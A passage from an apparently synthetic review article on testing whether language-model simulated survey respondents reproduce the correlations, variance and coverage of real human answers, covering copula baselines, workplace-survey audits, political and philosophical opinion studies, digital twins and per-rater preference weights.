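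The simplest baseline draws each answer independently from the human marginal distribution for that question, so it has no built-in correlations between questions. Any simulator meant to preserve covariance structure should beat it on measures of that structure.

A Gaussian copula also reproduces the dependence between pairs of questions, without a language model or any information about what the questions mean. It ranks the human answers to each question, converts the ranks into scores on a bell curve, and computes the correlations between these scores. It then draws scores for simulated people at random from a multivariate normal distribution with the same correlations, and turns each score back into an answer. For example, if 30% of the humans disagreed with a statement, the lowest 30% of the new scores for that statement become "disagree".

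A copula fitted to the same people it is scored against reproduces their sampling error along with their opinions, so it can score better than a new sample of real people. A copula fitted to other people from the same population is the fairer comparison, and shows what a researcher could achieve with an earlier survey or a pilot study. It is still a demanding baseline because, unlike a language model, it requires human answers to the test questions. This also means it can't be used for questions that nobody has asked before.

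The third baseline is held-out humans, people whom the tester leaves out of the reference sample. The tester scores them exactly as the simulated annotators are scored, so the noise floor appears as a row in the same table.

### Two audits of workplace surveys

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė used all three baselines in the August 2026 audit of 37 models. The human data came from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered questions in 2020 about their attitudes to organisational change, engagement with work and job performance. Each model simulated 100 of these employees, answering all 68 questions for each one from a profile of 11 facts such as age, education, position and organisation size.

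The audit's overall score runs from 0 to 1. The marginal distributions account for 25% of it, and the pattern correlation between the human and simulated matrices accounts for another 25%. A further 20% depends on how strongly answers within one questionnaire correlate with each other. Another 20% comes from comparing an indirect effect, the extent to which attitudes toward change are linked to performance through engagement. The remaining 10% comes from comparing differences between demographic groups.

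The best model, MiniMax M3, scored 0.81. A copula fitted to the 163 employees outside the simulated group scored 0.82, and the real answers of the 100 simulated employees scored 0.89. A copula fitted to all 263 employees scored 0.94, while independent sampling from the marginals scored 0.44. The models reproduced much of the structure, but the best of them only matched the copula fitted to the 163 other employees, which uses no background knowledge about work or people.

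The copula may have won only because it had human answers to learn from. To test whether the profiles would add anything, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė gave a copula the same 11 facts about each person, and its cross-validation score hardly changed. The follow-up suggests why. A regression fitted to the other 163 employees used the profiles to forecast each person's answers, but its forecasts were only 1.0% better than using those employees' overall answer frequencies. Nearly all of the covariance in this survey therefore comes from differences between people that the profiles don't record. To reproduce it, a simulator has to invent such differences, and most of the models made them too uniform across questions.

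The real employees' 0.89 is somewhat inflated because the same 100 people are also in the reference sample of 263. For the October follow-up, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore also scored each source against the 100 employees alone, and added a second sample of 100 real people drawn from the other 163.

| Source of answers | Score against all 263 | Score against the 100 simulated employees |
|---|---|---|
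| Second sample of 100 real people, average of 20 | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Copula fitted to all 263 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Copula fitted to the other 163, average of 20 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Median of 47 text-generating models | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The two columns rank the sources differently. The copula's published 0.82 was a slightly unlucky draw; its average over 20 draws is 0.86. But the reference group of 263 people includes those the copula was fitted to. Against the 100 employees alone, MiniMax M2.7 beats the copula, and eight models beat the average second sample of real people.

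This doesn't mean that those models are more humanlike than real people, because they had the profiles of the people they were scored against, while the second sample consisted of different people. Parts of the score are also very noisy, with two real samples agreeing at only 0.56 on the indirect effect and 0.53 on demographic differences. On the pattern of correlations, the second sample scored 0.73 and the best models 0.78, so a sample of 100 is too small to show whether the best models' patterns are any worse than real people's. The models did do worse on the marginal distributions, where the second sample scored 0.99 and no model scored above 0.90.

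Some other tests easily separated the two kinds of data even in samples of this size. In the August audit, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė trained a classifier to tell simulated respondents from real ones. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 99% of the time for the median model and 97% for the model that was hardest to detect. It did no better than chance at telling real answers from those generated by the copula fitted to all 263 people.

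They also trained a regression on each model's simulated data to predict job performance from attitudes and engagement, then tested it on real people. A regression trained on human data explained 28% of the variance in performance. For 20 of the 37 models, the regression trained on simulated data predicted performance less accurately than assigning everyone the average score. The follow-up tested for seven indirect effects that were absent among the humans. The median model showed two of them, and the copula showed none. A researcher exploring simulated data could easily mistake such effects for real ones.

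Newer models did not improve on these results. The follow-up added 11 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In eight of ten product lines, the newest release scored lower than its predecessor, and in five the drop was larger than the resampling noise. Claude Opus fell from 0.79 (version 4.7) to 0.74 (4.8) and 0.61 (5.5), although much of that decline comes from the noisy indirect effect. All these runs used minimal reasoning, which may put some newer models at a disadvantage. Combining models didn't help either. The August audit averaged all the models' answers for each persona, and the result scored 0.56, lower than every individual model, because averaging removed much of the variation between people.

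Baselines need checking too. In the first version of the August audit, the copula scored 0.69, below the best model's 0.71. A missing value in the analysis code gave the copula a zero for its marginal distributions, which were in fact nearly perfect. Running data from held-out humans through the same code would probably have exposed the mistake, since their score would also have been implausibly low.

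The audits provide little direct evidence about moral or political judgments. Engagement and job performance are not contested in the way that abortion and immigration are, and a model may have learned much more about how political opinions correlate. The data also come from a single online sample in one country, and three quarters of the participants were women.

### Respondents with no simulated counterpart

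A simulator can match the human correlation matrix exactly and still leave out some kinds of people. Suppose real people answer three yes/no questions independently, with half saying yes to each, so that all eight combinations of answers are equally common. Suppose also that a simulator produces only four combinations, no to everything and the three with exactly two yeses, each a quarter of the time. Half of the simulated people say yes to each question, and every pair of questions has a correlation of zero, as in the human data. But no simulated person says yes to all three questions or to only one, so half the human population has no exact counterpart.

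Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, propose a measure that compares whole sets of answers, treating each person's answers to all the questions as one point. The distance between two people is their average difference per question, scaled so that 0 means identical answers and 1 means opposite ends of the scale. For questions with unordered options, any two different answers count as 1.

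For each real person, they find the nearest simulated person. They take the 95th percentile of these distances, which focuses on people who are hard to match without letting a single outlier decide the result. The respondent coverage gap divides this by the same quantity among the humans:

$$\mathrm{RCG} = \frac{d^{95}_{H \to G}}{d^{95}_{H \to H}}$$

The numerator uses distances from humans to their nearest generated respondents, and the denominator uses distances from humans to their nearest other humans. If 95% of people have another human within 0.20, and 95% have a generated respondent within 0.25, the gap is 0.25/0.20, or 1.25. A value near 1 means that the simulation covers the population about as well as another human sample would.

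The off-support ratio has the same denominator as the coverage gap but measures distance in the other direction, from each simulated person to the nearest human. A high value means that some simulated people give combinations of answers unlike those of any real person in the sample. If the ratio is below 1 while the coverage gap is above 1, the simulated people cluster tightly around typical respondents, and the other respondents have no close simulated match.

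Kumagae and Kaneko used 100 questions from the US part of the World Values Survey and 100 from the 2024 American National Election Studies. They divided respondents into groups that shared up to eight attributes, such as sex, age and income, and simulated 100 people per group with each of six models. To check the measure, they also scored separate samples of real people, which scored 1.00 on both surveys.

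| Source of answers | Coverage gap, World Values Survey | Coverage gap, election survey | Off-support ratio, World Values Survey | Off-support ratio, election survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other real people | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gaussian copula | 1.04 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Independent sampling | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.20 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.22 | 1.35 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
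| gpt-oss-20b | 1.27 | 1.35 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.27 | 1.37 | 0.99 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.27 | 1.35 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.72 | 0.85 |

All six models covered real respondents less well than independent sampling did. On both surveys, Gemma, Gemini and Llama produced answers clustered around those of typical respondents. On the election survey, the other three models produced some simulated respondents unlike any real one.

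Independent sampling, however, matched the human percentages on each question and the models did not, so the models' coverage gaps could come from wrong percentages as well as from wrong combinations of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko therefore adjusted the simulated answers until each question's percentages matched the human ones. The models' gaps fell to between 1.13 and 1.15 on the World Values Survey and between 1.18 and 1.23 on the election survey, slightly better than independent sampling. The models' answers thus combined somewhat as human answers do, but they closed only 5% to 29% of the distance between independent sampling and real people. The adjustment may have weakened some links between answers, because it changed each question separately.

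The copula in the table was fitted to the people it was scored against. In groups large enough for a fair split, a copula fitted to other people scored 1.09 on the World Values Survey, closing about half the distance, and 1.11 on the election survey, closing 60%. Some of the remaining distance comes from the copula's crude handling of unordered options and missing answers, but the rest remains because marginal distributions and pairwise dependence don't fully describe a population.

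The models mainly failed to cover unusual people. When Kumagae and Kaneko used the median distance instead of the 95th percentile, Gemini and Llama covered humans better than independent sampling on both surveys, and Gemma did so on one. Generating more simulated people narrowed the gaps only slowly. With 10,000 simulated people for every 100 humans on the World Values Survey, three open models still had gaps of 1.09 to 1.13, while independent sampling had reached 1.00.

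The prompts probably worsened the models' results. Each call contained one question and at most three of the simulated person's earlier answers, which limited how far one answer could influence another. Showing all the earlier answers reduced the gap for every model on both surveys, and two results became clearly better than independent sampling. More reasoning and larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also helped in most cases. But no tested setting brought a language model's gap down to the copula's.

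Kumagae and Kaneko also tested the score that Williams and colleagues compute from group averages. On the World Values Survey, independent sampling scored 0.994 and two halves of the human data scored 0.995. A correlation matrix computed from individuals would differ between the two, because independent sampling leaves no correlations within a group. The coverage gap would reveal the simulator with only four kinds of people, which the correlation matrix would not, but it can't show which correlations are wrong or whether they are too strong, so a tester needs both measures.

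## What tests on political, moral and philosophical questions have found

Most tests on contested questions have found that simulated answers to different questions correlate more strongly than human answers do. Several also found that simulated answers vary along fewer dimensions than human answers, and some found correlations between questions that human answers don't link.

### The American public

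Barrie and Cerina made the broadest comparison, with 28 language models and 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey. They gave the models demographic personas and measured constraint with the first-component share and effective dependence, both computed from polychoric correlations. Effective dependence can be high when questions form several tight clusters, even if no general scale connects them. Across the models, simulated people showed substantially more constraint than real ones.

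Barrie and Cerina then conditioned on the persona traits, in effect comparing people who have the same traits. This reduced constraint far more for the simulated people than for the real ones. In the example used earlier to explain separate questioning, the human correlation of 0.27 would fall to about 0.12 among people with the same persona, because those people still differ in ways that connect their answers. The correlation from the simulator that relied heavily on the persona would fall from 0.63 to zero. Barrie and Cerina conclude that demographics account for more of the structure in simulated opinion than in real opinion.

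Random error in the human answers could explain part of the gap in constraint, but it explains the effect of conditioning less well. Error weakens the human correlations by roughly the same factor before and after conditioning, so it would make their drop smaller in absolute terms but not in proportion.

When Barrie and Cerina projected the simulated answers onto the human components, the leading component had too much of the variation and secondary structure was missing. Error in the human answers could matter more here, because it adds the same amount of variance to every component. If the questions had a reliability of 0.7, even a direction on which people didn't truly differ would have 30% as much variance as the average component. Some of the secondary structure that the models lack may therefore be noise. Correcting the human matrix for reliability before the projection would show how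 much.

### Philosophers

Philosophers' views don't line up on a single left–right scale, so simulating them tests whether models can reproduce a more complicated set of disagreements. Shi and Haupt wrote personas for 277 philosophers, giving each person's institution, PhD details, up to five specialisms and up to eight other interests. The models answered 100 questions as each philosopher, one question per prompt. Shi and Haupt count seven models, including one before and after fine-tuning.

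| | Variance per question | Share of top six components | Pattern correlation with humans | Strongest correlation between a profile detail and a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human philosophers | 0.062 | 22% | – | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.043 | 32% | 0.16 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.042 | 30% | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | 0.028 | 34% | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.029 | 29% | 0.04 | 0.79 |
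| Qwen 3 4B | 0.028 | 30% | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 28% | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.026 | 29% | 0.09 | 0.93 |

The human answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' answers. On ten questions, Claude gave the same answer for every philosopher. Shi and Haupt ran the models at temperature 0, but randomness would probably not have closed the gap. Adding the same share of randomness that GPT-5-mini had in the European test, 17.5%, would raise Claude's variance to about 0.052 and GPT-5.1's to 0.032, both still below the human figure.

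Six components explained 28–34% of the variance in the models' answers, compared with 22% in the philosophers' answers. The philosophers left 81% of the questions unanswered, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because the resulting sampling error tends to inflate the share of variance explained by the largest components. A fuller dataset might therefore show a wider gap.

Because of the missing data, even a perfect simulator would have had a pattern correlation well below 1. If the gaps fell at random, each human correlation rests on about ten philosophers and would be off by about 0.3. Assuming the true correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15, a perfect simulator would then score only about 0.4. If instead some 50 philosophers answered everything and the rest almost nothing, it would score about 0.7. Gaps in the models' own answers would lower either figure. Claude's 0.16,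 the highest score, is still a poor result.

The design of the test also made a good match unlikely. Each question was asked in a separate prompt, so only the profile could make a simulated philosopher's answers correlate, and profiles only weakly predict real philosophers' views. In the full 2020 survey, the strongest correlation between any profile detail and any view was 0.29. A specialism that correlated at 0.29 with each of two views would add only 0.08 to the correlation between them, but physicalism and atheism correlate at about 0.52. Most of that correlation must exist among philosophers with similar profiles, and asking each question separately cannot reproduce it.

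Where profiles do predict views, the models exaggerate the effect. In the full survey, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than other philosophers to favour an Aristotelian account of practical reason, but the average gap across the seven models was 69 points. In four models, specialists in the philosophy of biology were also more likely to hold the "biological view" of personal identity, by about 43 points on average, although the full survey found no significant difference. GPT-5.1's correlation between this specialism and this view was 0.93. The models may have been responding to the similar wording of the two.

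Comparing the highest correlations is somewhat unfair to the models, because the highest of thousands of correlations depends heavily on sample size and the number of specialists. The 277 philosophers included fewer than five specialists in each of the fields that Shi and Haupt examined for false effects, too few to rule those effects out. The full survey is better evidence. Setting the temperature to 0 also strengthens the correlations with profile details, but adding as much randomness as GPT-5-mini had would lower the 0.93 only to about 0.85.

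Some of the models' specialist effects had a real basis. Specialists in the philosophy of religion are much more likely to endorse theism, and GPT-5.1 got the direction of this link right. But its correlation of 0.88 is probably also exaggerated, because a correlation that high requires nearly all the specialists, and almost nobody else, to be theists.

Shi and Haupt also argue that the models group questions by surface topic. The leading component of GPT-4o's and Claude's answers depends mostly on questions about consciousness and the mind, while the leading human component combines logic, metaphysics and the philosophy of mind. That human component may be unreliable, because one of its five most important questions is whether other minds exist, and the philosophers in the sample barely disagreed about that.

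### Fine-tuning on philosophers' answers

To see whether training would help, Shi and Haupt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one response over another without a separate reward model. They used 3,434 examples from 226 philosophers in the 2009 edition of the survey. In each example, the preferred response was the philosopher's real answer and the rejected response was its opposite, such as "reject" instead of "accept".

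Training brought the distribution of correlations much closer to the human one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the two distributions, fell by 60%, from 0.155 to 0.062. But it only compares how many correlations are weak, moderate or strong, so a simulator could get a perfect score even if every correlation were between the wrong pair of questions. The pattern correlation, which does depend on which questions are paired, rose only from 0.06 to 0.08.

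Meanwhile, the answers became less diverse. Their average entropy, which is higher when answers are spread more evenly across the options, fell by 8.6%, and the variance per question fell by a third. On 15 questions, every simulated philosopher now gave the same answer. The marginal distributions also moved further from the human ones. But answers to some questions became more diverse, including the one about the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

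Shi and Haupt suggest several possible causes, including too little training data and a training objective that teaches the model a single correct answer. The objective seems a plausible cause because it rewards the model for ranking the real answer above its opposite and contains no term for the spread of answers across people. One small model and one training run aren't enough to show that preference training always involves this tradeoff.

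### The wrong questions

Williams and colleagues provide better evidence that a model can link the wrong questions, because they had far more human data. They tested Phi-3, a small 2024 model, with a persona prompt for each of ten groups. They also tested OpinionGPT, a version of the same model fine-tuned separately for each group on answers from Reddit forums. The pattern correlation with the World Values Survey was 0.16 for persona prompting and 0.09 for OpinionGPT. Two random halves of the human data agreed at 0.999, so sampling error can't explain the models' low correlations.

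OpinionGPT came closer to the human marginal distributions for eight of the ten groups, but its pattern of correlations was worse. When Williams and colleagues averaged the questions within 12 broad topics, the score for persona prompting rose to 0.24 and the score for OpinionGPT fell to −0.02. These correlations use group averages, so the failure is in how the models portray differences between groups. For instance, a model might exaggerate how much conservatives and liberals differ on religion while missing a difference between Germans and Americans.

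A simulated correlation can also have the wrong sign. People who consider something risky usually see less benefit in it. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) found a positive correlation between perceived risk and benefit in Qwen 2.5 Max's answers.

### Evidence that models know which opinions go together

Other studies have found that models reproduce human patterns well. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), Ma and Powell had 376 US adults rate how much they agreed with each of 64 statements on topics from the environment to public safety. This gave human correlations for 2,016 pairs of statements, ranging from −0.65 to 0.76. For example, wanting the government to prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with believing that more guns are bad for society.

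GPT-4o was then given a person's answer to one statement and asked to predict that person's answer to another. The 20,160 prompts covered every pair of statements in both directions, with every possible answer. The correlations between the given and predicted answers matched the human pattern at 0.80. The match was still 0.77 for pairs with dissimilar wording, so similar wording alone does not explain it. Wording did bias the predictions slightly, and GPT-4o tended to overestimate links between statements that sound more related than people's answers to them are.

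*Beyond Demographics*, a 2024 study of role-playing agents, also found that models can use one opinion to infer others selectively. It used a human survey to build a belief network, a map of how opinions are related, with 18 topics in two separate clusters. Giving an agent only a person's demographics did not make its opinions match that person's. Adding one of the person's real opinions greatly improved the match on topics in the same cluster, but not on the other topics. A model that turned any opinion into a general left–right position would probably have changed its answers in both clusters.

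Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, also tested models against Schwartz's circle of values, using a 57-item questionnaire that measures the 19 values in a later version of the theory. They compared GPT-4, Gemini Pro and four open models with 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. Each model completed the questionnaire 300 times for each kind of prompt, answering all the items in a single session each time.

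The basic prompt contained no persona, so little besides chance distinguished one run from the next, and the resulting correlations unsurprisingly did not resemble those found in people. The best results came from what Rozen and colleagues call a value anchor, an instruction to answer as a person who emphasises a particular value, such as "obeying all rules and laws". With these anchors, the simulated values formed a circle close to the human one.

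To compare the circles, they placed the values on a two-dimensional map with strongly correlated values close together, then aligned the simulated map with the human one. This mainly tests which values are neighbours and which are opposites. The anchors also create much of the variation. Because each simulated person is devoted to one value, they aren't a representative sample of the public, and the correlations among their values could be much stronger than the public's even if the circle has the right shape.

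Chulvi, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond words*, tested whether GPT-4o could answer questionnaires on psychological needs and values as a wide range of people would. They conclude that the model consistently applies "implicit theories" about how a person with given characteristics would respond. The 7,290 personas combined facts such as gender, life stage and income with a Big Five personality profile (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), according to a summary of the same title by Symanto, a company that sells AI tools for psychological analysis.

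On an established 24-item scale of the needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness, GPT-4o's answers reproduced the six groups of questions found in human samples from four countries, and each question belonged clearly to one group. To check that the model wasn't repeating published results, the team added questions on two needs for which no such results existed, excitement and transcendence. The 40 questions again formed distinct groups. Memorised findings therefore can't explain the whole result, but questions about the same need are worded similarly, which makes them easier to group than, say, opinions on abortion and taxation.

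The results on values were weaker. The model reproduced seven of the nine compatibilities between values in Schwartz's theory but only seven of the 12 conflicts. According to Symanto, the missing conflicts involved social change and minority worldviews, and the personas' cultural background had almost no effect on their answers. The model also associated female and non-binary personas too closely with universalism and benevolence. The philosophy study found similarly exaggerated links between groups and their values.

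These results are all consistent with the findings of over-correlation, because the models matched the pattern of human correlations rather than their strength. In Ma and Powell's study, GPT-4o's correlations were far too strong and clustered near −1 and 1.

### Predicting an answer and generating a person

Those extreme correlations don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o misunderstands how strongly opinions are related. Suppose two answers, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, correlate at $r$ among people. If the relationship is linear, the second answer is

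$$Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,e$$

where $X$ is the first answer and $e$ is everything else that affects the second. Someone asked to predict $Y$ from $X$ should guess $rX$. Across many predictions, the guesses correlate perfectly with $X$ whether $r$ is 0.1 or 0.9, because the best guess leaves out $e$. Ma and Powell asked GPT-4o for the answer a person would choose and ran it at almost zero temperature, so they mostly obtained best guesses. Rounding to the five answer options complicates this, but even a perfect predictor would have produced correlations much stronger than the human ones.

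For the same reason, their 0.80 is weaker evidence that GPT-4o knew the strength of the correlations than it appears. The human correlations roughly followed a bell curve. If that curve were centred on zero, a list giving only the sign of each correlation, as 1 or −1, would correlate with the full list at $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. GPT-4o may have known more than the signs, since not all its estimates were extreme, but the signs alone could have produced this result. Knowing the direction of the correlation for 2,016 pairs of attitudes is still a considerable achievement.

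A simulated annotator that gives its best guess to every question will produce answers that correlate too strongly with each other, even if its knowledge is perfect. Suppose one persona trait correlates at 0.4 with each of two answers, and nothing else connects the answers.

| | Variance of each answer | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Best guesses from the trait | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
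| Best guesses plus independent variation | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The best guesses have exactly the right covariance but far too little variance, so their correlation is 1. With more than one trait, the correlation would be lower but usually still too high. This could partly explain why many tests find both too little variance and too much correlation. It can't be the whole explanation, because the answers in *Answering the persona, not the person* varied with the persona about three times as much as accurate best guesses would.

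Simulating a realistic person requires drawing each answer at random from the right distribution and keeping later answers consistent with earlier ones. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) tests this on Jev, one of the decision models mentioned earlier, using linked answers from the American Trends Panel, a repeated US survey run by the Pew Research Center. The study compares predictions for the whole population, predictions based on a person's real earlier answers, and simulated people built from Jev's own answers.

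In several comparisons, models predicted a person's answers more accurately when given some of that person's real answers. But accurate predictions for individuals didn't reliably reproduce how answers vary together in a real population. The correlations in the simulated data were sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. Conditioning each new answer on ones the model had already generated improved the joint structure in only some cases.

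Reversing the order of the questions also changed the generated population in both of the three-question cases tested. With a consistent set of probabilities, order can't matter. Suppose a model assigns a 50% probability to a yes on question A and, after that yes, an 80% probability to a yes on question B. Then 40% of the simulated people should say yes to both. If the same model is given B first and assigns 50% to a yes on B and, after that yes, 60% to a yes on A, only 30% will say yes to both. At least one of these estimates must be wrong, and the strength of the correlation will depend on which order the tester chose. Question order affects people too, but a researcher can run the simulation in both orders and use the difference as a check that needs no human data.

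### Digital personas and digital twins

Giving simulated annotators more information about a person might fix some of these problems. In 2026, two groups tested simulated annotators that had access to a real person's earlier survey answers. These simulations are often called digital personas or digital twins.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built personas of people in a long-running panel of Dutch households. Some personas had only 34 background facts about the person, while others also had a written summary of the person's answers from before 2023, or the summary plus the most relevant answers themselves. The researchers compared the simulated answers with the same people's later answers. They sampled 500 people for each of two prediction tasks and tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5.

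More personal information made the simulated answers to individual questions more accurate. On the panel's core questionnaires, which cover subjects such as politics, religion and health, the share of simulated answers that exactly matched the real ones rose from 48% with no personal information to 54% in the best setting. The distance between the simulated and human marginal distributions fell from 0.53 to 0.30, where 0 means identical.

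Jia and colleagues tested structure by sorting the real people into clusters with similar answers, doing the same for their simulated counterparts, and checking whether the same people ended up together. They measured the match with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. On the core questionnaires, nine of the 12 combinations of model and persona scored 0.000. The best score, 0.133, came from Claude Haiku 4.5 with relevant earlier answers, which did not help the other models.

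That is a failure to place individuals in the right cluster, not a failure to reproduce the correlations. A simulator could match the human correlation matrix exactly and still score zero if it gave realistic combinations of views to the wrong people. The score also depends on whether people form clear clusters, and many survey populations don't. Repeating the clustering on a second set of answers from the same people would show how high the index could realistically go.

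Zhang and Ma looked directly at how answers group together, using questionnaires on the Big Five traits. Their twins were given different amounts of information, from no personal details to a full set of the person's other survey answers. In one of their two datasets, Gemma 4 31B reproduced the five expected groups of questions with every kind of input. The other three models did so with only some kinds of input, and one of them, Qwen 3.5 Plus, did so with just one kind.

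However, no model passed a stricter test called metric invariance, which requires each question to be as strongly tied to its trait in the simulation as it is among people. More than half the questions failed, and the ties were often stronger in the simulation. As with values and needs, the models reproduced the human grouping of questions better than the strength of the ties.

Zhang and Ma found that the twins' trait scores related to other measures most realistically when the input contained either the full set of answers or those most relevant to personality. Demographics alone did worse, which is consistent with *Beyond Demographics*. Even with the richest input, the relationships didn't match the strength of those in humans.

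### Why some correlations come out too weak

Correlations that are too weak are less common in these tests, but they occurred in some of Jev's comparisons and probably in Huang and colleagues' survey of teachers. Differences in questioning method, topic or population could explain why the results differ.

Simulators have produced correlations that are too strong on US politics, on European social attitudes and on Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's workplace questions, where 42 of 47 runs of text-generating models exceeded the average correlation among the same 100 people. Topic therefore explains little of the exaggeration, but it may matter more for the pattern of correlations. GPT-4o matched the human pattern at 0.80 on US political attitudes, and the median model reached 0.73 on workplace questions, but nothing exceeded 0.16 on philosophy. This is possibly because political opinions often appear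 together in text, while few writers discuss both material composition and the aim of philosophy. However, the philosophy test also had much noisier human data and less informative personas, so topic may not be the cause.

There is little evidence on whether models over-correlate most when compared with people who pay little attention to politics. The results from philosophers don't settle this, because the personas and the questions both differ from those in a public opinion survey. A researcher could test it by splitting the General Social Survey respondents by education or political interest and repeating Barrie and Cerina's comparison in each group.

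An explanation based on both the questioning method and the persona's contents fits more of the results. When models answered each question separately, correlations were probably almost absent in Huang and colleagues' survey of teachers but far too strong in Suchecki and Florès's European test, where the personas included 21 value ratings. When models answered the questions in a single session, correlations were too strong in Robinson's European test and in the workplace surveys, where the models had no training on linked answers. These comparisons also differ in model and questionnaire, so they support the explanation but don't prove it.

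The tests cover several generations of models, and few of the political ones used recent leading models.

| Test | Models | Strength of correlations | Pattern of correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozen and colleagues, values | GPT-4, Gemini Pro and open models, 2023–24 | not the focus | close to the human circle with value anchors |
| Williams and colleagues, World Values Survey | Phi-3, 2024 | mixed | poor |
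| Libovický, World Values Survey | small open models, 2023–24 | often too strong | varied by model |
| Ma and Powell, US attitudes | GPT-4o, 2024 | far too strong, partly by design | good |
| Chulvi and colleagues, needs and values | GPT-4o, 2024 | not the focus | good for needs, mixed for values |
| Shi and Haupt, philosophy | GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and older models, to late 2025 | too strong | poor, with noisy human data |
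| Barrie and Cerina, US attitudes | 28 models, to early 2026 | too strong | leading dimension overemphasised |
| Zhang and Ma, personality | Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek V4-Flash and others, to 2026 | often too strong | partly reproduced |
| *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, US surveys | Jev, 2026 | too strong or too weak | depended on question order |

As in the workplace surveys, newer models don't clearly do better. GPT-5.1 exaggerated specialist effects more than any other model in the philosophy study and matched the human pattern no better than GPT-4o did. The most recent leading model tested on political questions is GPT-6.1 Sol. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* ran it in October 2026, with all of a persona's questions in one call.

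## Testing preferences between AI responses

Developers who train chatbots on simulated labels usually show simulated annotators two responses to the same prompt and ask which is better. Findings from surveys about issues like immigration or the minimum wage may not carry over to these choices, which depend on much besides a rater's values. Two raters have seldom judged the same pair of responses, so a tester usually can't correlate the choices directly.

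### What a preference label contains

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for differences between responses that predict people's choices in seven preference datasets. Many of the differences they found concern style. On LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, headings, lists and bold text raised a response's chance of winning by 19 percentage points after controlling for length, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. In the Community Alignment dataset, an emphasis on sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points. That could reflect people's values, or just irritation at advice they hadn't asked for.

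Differences in taste between raters can create correlations between their choices that have nothing to do with the topic, whereas a taste they all share changes only the percentage who choose each answer. For example, if some people like long answers and others like short ones, their choices between two answers about abortion may correlate with their choices between two answers about tax, even if their views on abortion and tax are unrelated. A simulator could reproduce this correlation without capturing anything about people's political views.

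The responses people choose between also limit what we can learn from their preferences. Participants in both PRISM and Community Alignment were asked to start conversations about their values. Movva and colleagues found that the competing responses in PRISM differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage with the question, while those in Community Alignment differed more in content and values. Participants' choices in PRISM may therefore reveal more about who dislikes refusals than about who holds traditional values.

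### Giving each rater a set of weights

The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two responses' scores into a probability of choosing one over the other, and standard reward models use the same scores for everyone. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, instead give each rater their own score, built from features that all raters share:

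$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_{ik}\,\big[f_k(x,y_1)-f_k(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

Here $f_k(x,y)$ is how much of feature $k$ response $y$ has, and $w_{ik}$ is the weight that rater $i$ puts on that feature. Suppose a rater has a weight of 1 on traditional values and 0.5 on length, and one response is a unit more traditional than the other. If the responses are equally long, the rater chooses the more traditional one 73% of the time. If the more traditional one is two units shorter, the effects cancel and the rater chooses it half the time.

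The weights make it possible to compare people who never judged the same responses. A test would go as follows:

1. Score every response on the same set of features.
2. Write a persona for each real rater, and have the simulated rater judge the same comparisons as that person.
3. Fit a set of weights to each rater's choices, using the same procedure for humans and simulated raters.
4. Compute the covariance matrix of the weights across the humans, and another across the simulated raters.
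5. Compare the two matrices in strength, pattern and dimensionality, and compare random halves of the human raters to find the noise floor.

Barreto and colleagues learn the features from many people's choices, then freeze them, so that a new person's weights can be estimated from only a few comparisons. They also prove a bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new people. With a fixed number of raters, the bound never reaches zero, however many comparisons each rater makes. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comes from a different rater. Collecting one comparison per rater therefore helps with predicting choices, but it is a poor way to estimate covariance because one choice per person gives almost no information about whether a taste for one feature goes with a taste for another.

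Movva and colleagues derive features from differences between the response texts, without using the labels. They extract 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active in a typical pair. Predictions from these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance. A test that used only these features would therefore miss any differences between humans and simulated raters in the remaining third of the predictable signal.

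### Why both groups need the same features

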